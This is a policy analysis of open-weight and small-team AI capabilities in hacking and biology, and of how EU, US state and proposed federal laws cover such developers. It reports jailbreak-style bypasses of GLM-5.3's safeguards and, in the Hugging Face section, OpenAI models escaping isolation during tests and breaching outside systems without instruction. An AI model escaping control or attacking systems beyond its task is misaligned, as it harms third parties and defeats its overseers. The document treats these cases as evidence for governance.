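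Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find security flaws and held back the weights for two weeks because of its capabilities. On CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds known flaws, it scored 84.5%, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, so even within cybersecurity, the lag behind the frontier depends on the skill being tested.

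Government evaluators at Japan's AI Safety Institute also found a large improvement, rating GLM-5.3's ability to develop attacks at more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) judged that the model could build complete attacks autonomously, as Mythos Preview could. They used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from this comparison, but the Japanese result supports its view of the model's ability.

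If GLM-5.3 does match Mythos Preview, the lag between Anthropic's announcement and Z.ai's release of the weights was under five months. Barry estimates a longer lag of 6 to 7 months, perhaps because he counts back from October or because GLM-5.3 scores slightly below Mythos on his index.

According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 has the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes the whole improvement to reinforcement learning and synthetic practice environments. A small team could try the same training on downloaded weights, although Z.ai may have used far more compute than such a team could afford.

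### Biology

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to 2025, found that the best general models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. It put open-weight models 4 to 8 months behind the best models in general ability. If the lag is similar in biology, today's open-weight models can probably outperform those experts too.

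CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that the leaders have a much smaller advantage in scientific knowledge than in hacking:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| FrontierScience (harder science problems) | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| ExploitBench (developing attacks) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

GPQA scores are close to the maximum, which may hide a real difference. Neither science test measures whether a model can help a novice succeed in a laboratory. When CAISI asked sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct. The best public test of what a malicious team could add is still OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, which is now more than a year old.

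Specialized biological models learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, and take far less compute. The start-up EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, a protein model, with about 10^24 FLOP in 2024. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit, used roughly twice as much for its DNA model, Evo 2. At $2 per chip-hour, the runs would cost about $1.1 million and $2.5 million. Both models are far below the frontier in general ability.

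In 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses don't infect people, and the Arc Institute had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data. The project also needed experts to choose the designs and do the laboratory work. Specialized models may therefore help experts much more than novices, whereas a general chatbot could help a novice with the practical steps.

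### Using more compute at the time of the attack

An attacker can partly make up for a weaker model by letting it work for longer. Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from 2 million to 10 million tokens per task. The Decoder reports that the length of hacking task the model could complete, measured by how long a person would need, rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. The study found that this length had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the increase equals about ten months of progress, which is longer than the lag the study measured for open-weight models.

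The leaders can use more tokens too, so followers don't catch up by using more. But if a harm needs a fixed level of ability, extra tokens could make an existing model dangerous months before a better one arrives. Weaker models may benefit less from the extra tokens, however. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of AISI's simulated network and then stalled, even when allowed up to 100 million tokens.

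Repeated attempts can help as well. If a model has the same chance p of succeeding in each run, then

chance of at least one success in n runs = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Kimi K3 succeeded in one run out of ten. If its true success rate was 10%, ten more runs would have a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 runs would have a 90% chance. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even at $85 each, 22 runs would cost less than $1,900. But the true rate could be much lower than 10%, and on a real network every failed attempt might alert the defenders.

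The price of a successful run also leaves out the cost of learning how to use the model. The Firefox attacks that Lee described cost about $1,000 per release, but Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, put the total research cost at more than $100,000, or at least $17,000 for each of the six releases. They spent around $100,000 more on Chrome and never broke into it. An organized criminal group could afford these sums, but most individuals couldn't.

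### Whether a follower's model adds any risk

Supporters of open releases often argue that regulators should consider only marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do. If attackers already have an equally good model, one more makes little difference. Better defenses would reduce the harm further.

For most small teams this is a good argument. Once anyone can download GLM-5.3, a team that builds a slightly worse hacking model adds very little. Many attackers may not need the new abilities anyway. Sanabria writes in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that opportunistic criminals still do well with flaws that are years old. He saw some evidence that attackers used AI for tasks such as phishing, but as of September he hadn't seen much that they commonly used it to create attacks on unknown flaws.

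Defenders have also made gains. After getting access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Fasano and colleagues report that companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Open-weight models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI breached its systems.

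The argument is much weaker for the first open-weight model to reach a new level. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) described a growing belief among Western cybersecurity agencies that nobody could keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users any longer. But in August, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, Epoch AI still found no open-weight model at the level of Mythos. OpenAI and Anthropic controlled who could use models at that level, so most attackers had no access to one as good as GLM-5.3. Its release therefore added a lot to what they could do.

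Small increases in capability can also add up. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out within about ten weeks, each better at hacking than the last. Someone who compared each release only with the one before could approve all of them and miss how much attackers had gained over the summer.

Mozilla's work in April also did not make Firefox safe from GLM-5.3 in September and October. The most recent of those attacks also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after Ament and colleagues reported it. Papadatos, a critic of open releases quoted in The Next Web, points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Lambert expects the surge in newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

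In biology, another general chatbot with the same scientific knowledge as GLM-5.2 would probably add little risk, because anyone can already download that model. A specialized model could add much more, since a few million dollars may be enough to train the first one that can do a particular kind of biological design.

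## Which developers current and proposed laws cover

Most laws on frontier AI don't cover a specialized biological model like Evo 2, whatever it can do. Illinois's law, for example, applies only to models with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible uses. For general-purpose models, coverage depends mainly on training compute. Several laws add stricter duties for developers with high revenue or spending.

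### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the lowest compute thresholds and exempts no developer for having few staff or little revenue. As a rough guide, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Providers of these models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source license can skip most of the documentation, but not the copyright policy or the summary.

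The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the open-source exemption does not apply to such a model. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can try to persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute.

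The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider benchmark results, training data and the number of users, so it could designate a very efficient model from a small team if someone notices the model. However, the Act mostly applies to models that a provider places on the EU market, and a team that uses its model only internally may never place it there.

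Under the Commission's guidelines, a team that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2.5, that threshold is about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute, and would cost about $2.2 million to reach at $2 per chip-hour. Fine-tuning runs like s1, which took about 10^19 FLOP, fall far below the threshold.

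These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a start-up without revenue could be fined up to €15 million.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

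Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarize their risk assessments, and tell the state about risks from models they use internally. California's civil penalties apply only to these large developers, so smaller frontier developers have much less to fear if they breach their own duties.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law and takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days.

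Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act's core requirements as substantially the same as California's and New York's. The main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

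The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident counts only if a model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A small team's model could plausibly do any of these, but a developer's duties depend on its compute and revenue.

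Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that these states' laws apply to any developer whose models people there can use, wherever the developer is based. That includes practically every major frontier developer in the world.

But the laws may cover fewer leading models than legislators expected. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so they aren't frontier models under these laws. If Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold, it is still a large frontier developer, but its framework and transparency reports have to cover only the models above the threshold. A competitor that built equally good models without using more than 10^26 FLOP on any of them wouldn't be a frontier developer.

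Crowell & Moring cite a projection that about 30 models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If outsiders have overestimated other companies' compute as they did Anthropic's, the real numbers will be lower.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a federal version of these rules with three tiers. Each tier adds to the duties of the one below it.

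| Tier | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a risk framework; register with the government; undergo a yearly independent audit; report on risks from internal use |
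| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether its safety measures are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

A developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. The hypothetical Larkspur could spend its whole billion dollars on AI and stay in the lowest tier because it sells nothing. A start-up that spent the same amount and earned $100 million over three years would count as large under the bill, but not under the state laws. A company that earned $600 million a year and spent only $500 million on AI over three years would count as large in Illinois, but not under the bill.

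Ownership can also change a developer's tier, because the bill adds up the revenue and spending of affiliated companies. Its definition of an affiliate mentions only control through an intermediary, so a literal reading leaves out a start-up that a large company owns directly. The Illinois law covers both direct and indirect control. Neither measure would combine Google's revenue with Mirendil's unless Google's investment in Mirendil gave Google control.

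According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict work on a model by any frontier developer, including those in the lowest tier, if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would also cover the developer's internal use of the model. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only based on new findings.

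But the secretary would have to learn about the danger in time. Very large developers must hire outside organizations to assess them, and those organizations must refer an imminent risk to the secretary within 72 hours. Smaller developers don't have to hire an assessor, so the government would depend mainly on incident reports and tips from the public to learn about risks from them.

The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but only Congress could lower them. The official would have to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, even though such gains are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP today will take less than 10^26 in under five months.

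The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The company in the example above, with high revenue and modest AI spending, would then lose most of its duties.

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

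### Licensing without a licensing law

The US government has already controlled some releases without waiting for Congress. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it didn't create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

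An October Lawfare article called the result a de facto licensing system. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation describes it similarly in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, criticizing the administration for "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

Without published criteria, a small developer can't tell whether it needs permission. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Having no fixed threshold could help the government act against an unusually capable model from a small team, but the known cases so far involve two of the largest American developers, whose models the government was already watching.

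Control before release also does little about a team the government doesn't know about. Anthropic could withdraw its models because they ran on systems it controlled, but a team can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would cover developers regardless of their compute or revenue. It would ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would apply to any "person or entity". An individual could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could be dissolved, which Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty".

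The bill would also ban systems with any one of six "precursor" traits. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), these include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

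Reason, a magazine that opposes the bill, argues that this would ban models already in use, since the sponsors said that today's AI can hack into computers and automate AI research. That reading is plausible. The bill forbids developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, even internally, and its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A hospital that downloaded GLM-5.3 to test its own security could therefore break the law without training anything.

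This would be the broadest of these rules for small teams. It would cover a fine-tuned model or a specialized biological model that no compute threshold covers if the model had a listed trait, though someone would still have to test for that trait.

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before public release. Roll Call reports that Casar said the pause wouldn't apply to all AI systems. Sanders and Casar introduced the bill in September 2026, and it will also lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Casar has said a narrower ban on AI that improves itself should be a priority for the next Congress.

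### What counts toward a threshold

The same project can fall above or below a compute threshold depending on which work counts toward it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a broad standard that would be harder to game. The table compares this standard with the rules the Commission has issued and with the nearly identical wording of the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act.

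| Source of compute | European Commission | Illinois law and FRONTIER Act | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning by the same developer | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Synthetic data the developer generates | Counts if private | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Failed runs and discarded versions | Excluded | Not mentioned | Counts |
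| Training the developer's own teacher model | Excluded | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Training someone else's open-weight model | Separate one-third rule | Unclear | Excluded |

Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher model, 2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data, 3 × 10^25 on failed runs, 4 × 10^25 on the final run and 10^25 on reinforcement learning afterward. If the American rules count only what they mention, the total is 5 × 10^25, for the final run and reinforcement learning. The Commission's total also includes the synthetic data and comes to 7 × 10^25. The broad standard includes everything, for a total of 1.8 × 10^26. The company would have used almost twice the American threshold without training any model above it.

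Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's low reported cost for V3 as an example of the problem. The figure left out the cost of the model from DeepSeek's R1 family that served as V3's teacher. They also criticize the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for recommending that developers leave discarded branches of a project out of their accounting, because a company could then move much of its work into exempt categories.

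There is a reasonable case for leaving out failed runs. If the law counted them, two equally capable models could have very different totals because one team made more mistakes. Counting them makes more sense if regulators care about what the developer can do next as well as the model it has just built.

Even the broad standard would leave out many small teams. Magic's five large training runs add up to about 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the EU threshold. Distillation could also put equally good models on opposite sides of the threshold, because a company that trains its own teacher model would have to count all of that training, while a start-up that buys answers from Claude would count only the compute used to generate them.

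Casper and colleagues exclude the compute used to train other developers' open-weight models from a developer's total, because the amount may be unknown and anyone can already use those models. They suggest still counting a developer's own recent releases, such as those from the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, download it again and restart its count from zero. They also exclude compute used only to make a model safer, to avoid discouraging that work.

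The American wording leaves unclear whether a team that fine-tunes another developer's large model counts as a frontier developer. It counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the preceding model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a team that fine-tuned it for $14 might count. But both texts also describe a frontier developer as someone who trains a model using that much computing power, which suggests that the team must have used the compute itself. This has mattered little in practice so far, since estimates for open-weight models such as Kimi K2.5 are far below 10^26 FLOP.

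### Five developers under these rules

The next table shows how the rules apply to five developers if each one offers its model in both the EU and the United States, and if the foreign developer uses about as much compute as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro.

| Developer | EU AI Act | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Superintelligence ban | US executive action in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher with a base model, 10^24 FLOP | Basic duties | Missed | Missed | Banned if it has a listed trait | No known case |
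| Large company with a frontier model, 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Systemic-risk duties | Model missed | Model missed | Probably banned | Reached Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Team that fine-tunes an open-weight model | Usually missed | Missed if the original is below 10^26 FLOP | Missed if the original is below 10^26 FLOP | Banned if it has a listed trait | No known case |
| Billion-dollar start-up without revenue, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Systemic-risk duties | Lower tier | Lowest tier | Probably banned | No known case |
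| Foreign open-weight developer, about 10^25 FLOP | Systemic-risk duties if the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP | Missed | Missed | Banned if it has a listed trait, but hard to enforce | No known case |

The large company's model falls below the American thresholds even though it could be one of the best in the world. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is only slightly higher than this model's, at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The company may already be a large frontier developer because of another model, in which case it has a framework and staff who know how to apply it. It could voluntarily apply the framework to this smaller model too. Illinois encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but doesn't require it.

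Only the EU's basic duties apply to the single researcher. These mostly concern documentation and copyright, and don't require testing for dangerous capabilities. This would be true even if the model were as capable as one trained with fifty times as much compute, unless the Commission designated it as posing systemic risk.

A team that fine-tunes an existing model is the hardest to cover with a compute threshold, because even a dangerous modification can take very little compute. The original developer may have duties, but those duties don't require the fine-tuning team to test the new version.

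The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain V4 Pro, so about 3% more compute in later training would push the model over the EU threshold. It is well below the American thresholds, which are ten times higher. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, would be outside the states' large-developer tier even if it trained a much bigger model, because it earned only $105 million in 2025. Even if an American law did cover a Chinese developer, a US court might struggle to collect a fine from it, and no order could recall weights that people had already downloaded.

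Larkspur, the billion-dollar start-up, could complete a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a little over six months. Every compute threshold would cover it, but its revenue would be too low to trigger the most useful American duties, which are to have a risk framework and an audit. It would still have to publish a transparency report when it releases the model, with details such as the release date and intended uses. The FRONTIER Act would also require the results of any risk assessment conducted under the developer's framework, but Larkspur wouldn't be required to have a framework.

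If Larkspur kept the model for its own research, it wouldn't even have to publish that report, since the duty begins when a developer makes a model available to others. It would still have to report certain incidents. Under the FRONTIER Act, these would include any loss of control over the model. In Illinois, it would have to report a loss of control only if someone died or was injured, or if the incident met another part of the definition.

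## Whether rules should target companies, models or a lower compute level

Legislators could close some of these gaps by changing what triggers a developer's legal duties. One proposal is to regulate any company that spends enough on AI, instead of counting training compute. Anthropic would keep the compute threshold but lower it tenfold. Either change would cover more of the large companies' models but would do much less about small teams.

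### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make the fullest case for regulating companies. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. In their view, nobody yet knows which properties make a model dangerous or how to measure them, so for now regulation should mainly help the government and the public find out. They therefore think a law's coverage shouldn't depend on knowing what those properties are.

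A law could name dangerous properties directly, such as a strong tendency to deceive people. But developers would then have a reason not to look for them. Such properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect.

Training compute is only a proxy for danger, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is becoming a less reliable one. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and math and was almost certainly trained with less compute than the bill's threshold.

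They also expect compute to become harder to define. If a model keeps learning after release, regulators might have to count all the compute used to run it. Or suppose a model above the threshold discovers a better architecture, and its developer uses that architecture to train an equally capable model below the threshold. Regulators would have to decide whether the same duties apply to the new model.

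The rest of the argument is that rules about individual models would handle some risks badly because those risks don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together as one system. It might also own a skilled agent that lacks knowledge of how to make pathogens and a weaker model that has it, and the two could be much more dangerous together than apart.

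Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it doesn't change after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They think AI is more like the financial product. A covered developer might have to report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it had found in any of its models. This would solve the problem of the large company whose best model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, because its duties would no longer depend on that model's training compute.

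### The billion-dollar trigger

Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. A legislature could count only spending on compute, or combine a spending test with a compute test. It could also impose duties on a whole company for training one large model, such as one that took 10^26 FLOP or $100 million of compute.

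A company might split itself up to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that few companies are big enough for this to matter.

Research spending is a better test than revenue for a start-up that sells nothing, but the sample law's threshold of more than $1 billion a year is high. Larkspur would narrowly escape it because it has exactly $1 billion. Mirendil has raised $1.2 billion and would be covered only if it spent nearly all of that in one year. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, may also be too small. The research compute spending it disclosed before going public was less than a twentieth of OpenAI's $5 billion, though its spending has probably grown since.

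Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their company-based approach could miss dangerous models from smaller developers. If such models spread widely, the approach would still be necessary for the leading companies but might not be enough. They admit they lack "any very good answer" for everyone else. A second set of company rules might work as long as only a manageable number of firms could build such models. Strict limits on using and possessing models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are most confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

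Their criticism of compute thresholds has held up well. Anthropic has disclosed that some frontier Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as they would have predicted. But a spending threshold also relies on the scale view. It still covers a large company that finds a way to train with less compute, because the company is still large. Like a compute threshold, though, it does not cover a small team that finds such a method.

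### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, would use them only to decide which models deserve a closer look. Transformer's article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the veto of SB 1047, describes a system in which developers would test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities, and the government would restrict only those that failed.

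Without a filter, regulators would have to require tests of every new model. Large companies could afford this, but many start-ups couldn't, and most of the tests would be of models that obviously pose no risk. Other filters have their own problems. For example, a regulator can't know how many users a model has until after its release.

Transformer also doubted that a developer would train a frontier model in secret, since few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie about it to the government. That argument was more convincing in 2024. A run of 10^25 FLOP now costs about $11 million at $2 per chip-hour, so many more organizations could afford to try.

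The article suggested raising the threshold if tests of the next generation of models found nothing dangerous. Tests have since found dangerous capabilities, so after Mythos and GLM-5.3, a regulator following this plan would have no reason to raise the threshold for hacking.

Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, identified three problems with using compute even as a filter:

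- Some compute adds much more capability than the rest. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, went from 10% to 71% on the AIME math test through reinforcement learning that took only a fifth as much compute as pretraining. A simple total treats both kinds of compute alike.
- Legal totals leave out some of the work. Reward models, for instance, score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Building a good one can take a lot of compute, which the rules generally don't count.
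- A model becomes more capable after training when someone connects it to tools or gives it longer to think.

They still saw advantages in using compute. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, an auditor can check the amount afterward, and the figure is roughly comparable across companies. They also expected new capabilities to keep appearing first in the models trained with the most compute.

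Governments could update the threshold from time to time if better pretraining were the only change, they wrote. But developers keep finding new ways to turn compute into capability, so a new number might not be enough. This is a fair criticism of any plan to fix the rules by lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25.

Versions of SB 1047 also covered models below the compute threshold if they were as capable as those above it. Transformer calls such a clause "a bit of a fudge". It could cover an efficient Claude model or a very good model from Magic, but someone would have to test the model before knowing whether the law applied.

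### Anthropic's proposal for 10^25

Anthropic supported California's SB 53 in 2025 and described the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 FLOP for large developers' models, according to IT之家. On October 16, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected the next day. He said that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill as written would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

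A threshold of 10^25 FLOP wouldn't currently cover the small teams that have done the most with little compute. Magic's $4 million run used about a sixth of that, and Mirendil's whole compute budget for Mirendil-Base would buy less than 10^25 FLOP at $2 per chip-hour. The EU already uses this threshold, so an American start-up that sells a model above it in Europe is subject to it whatever the US does.

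Sacks's stronger point is about the future. Mirendil could now pay for many training runs of 10^25 FLOP, and other well-funded start-ups will be able to as well. The bill's effect on them would then depend on whether it also sets a minimum company size. Since June, Anthropic has recommended rules only for large developers, and a bill that kept that limit would exempt most start-ups.

Safety advocates attacked the draft as too weak. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that outside evaluators could certify themselves, without a license or common standards. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model, and the court would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, users and the public. Anthropic's draft would cover more models than the FRONTIER Act but give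 the government less power over them, because the Act would let the commerce secretary order a suspension directly.

Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the language that overrides state law.

On December 4, Sam McCandlish used Anthropic's compute disclosure to defend the lower threshold. He argued that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models because many recent gains have come from better algorithms. He also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic may have more models between the two thresholds.

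The disclosure is good evidence for his main claim. But the models he describes come from a company with billions of dollars in revenue, so they support a company-based trigger at least as well as they support a lower compute threshold.

### What happened at Hugging Face

McCandlish gave another example. He said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face outside regulation.

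The incident happened in the summer of 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of its models' hacking ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models ran with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure what they could do. They got around the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which nobody had instructed them to attack.

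OpenAI later published its findings and let outside researchers examine information about the attack. Newton (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that American law didn't require the company to make so much detail public.

The example only partly supports McCandlish. It shows that a serious incident can happen without triggering much legal oversight, but not that the compute threshold was the reason. McCandlish can't see OpenAI's figures, so he would need other evidence that its models were below 10^26 FLOP.

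A lower threshold might not have made the incident reportable either. *California SB 53* (2025) counts loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so lawyers could argue about whether the escape met that definition. If it didn't, California would have to change the definition as well as the threshold.

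OpenAI is also one of the largest AI developers, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's billion-dollar trigger would easily cover it, whatever its models' training compute. A capability test might have helped too, since Epoch AI said it already expected frontier models to be able to carry out such an attack, based on expert assessments and hacking benchmarks. The case is therefore a good argument for broader duties on large companies, but it provides little evidence about small ones.

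### How many models a lower threshold would cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast with 90% confidence that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They expected 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP. By their figures, lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would cover roughly twice as many models.

The projection of models above 10^26 FLOP that Crowell & Moring cited comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It assumes that investment in the largest training run triples each year, so that the leading cluster costs $200 billion by 2030, and that the compute used in the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. Other assumptions give very different results:

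| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

Epoch AI counts only notable models, those that are highly cited, state of the art or otherwise important. It counts versions of the same base model once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are one model. It says that for thresholds far below the frontier, the true number of models could easily be four times its count.

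Outsiders can't properly compare these forecasts with the number of models that exist in December 2026, because most developers don't disclose their training compute. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the median forecast for 10^26 FLOP was too high.

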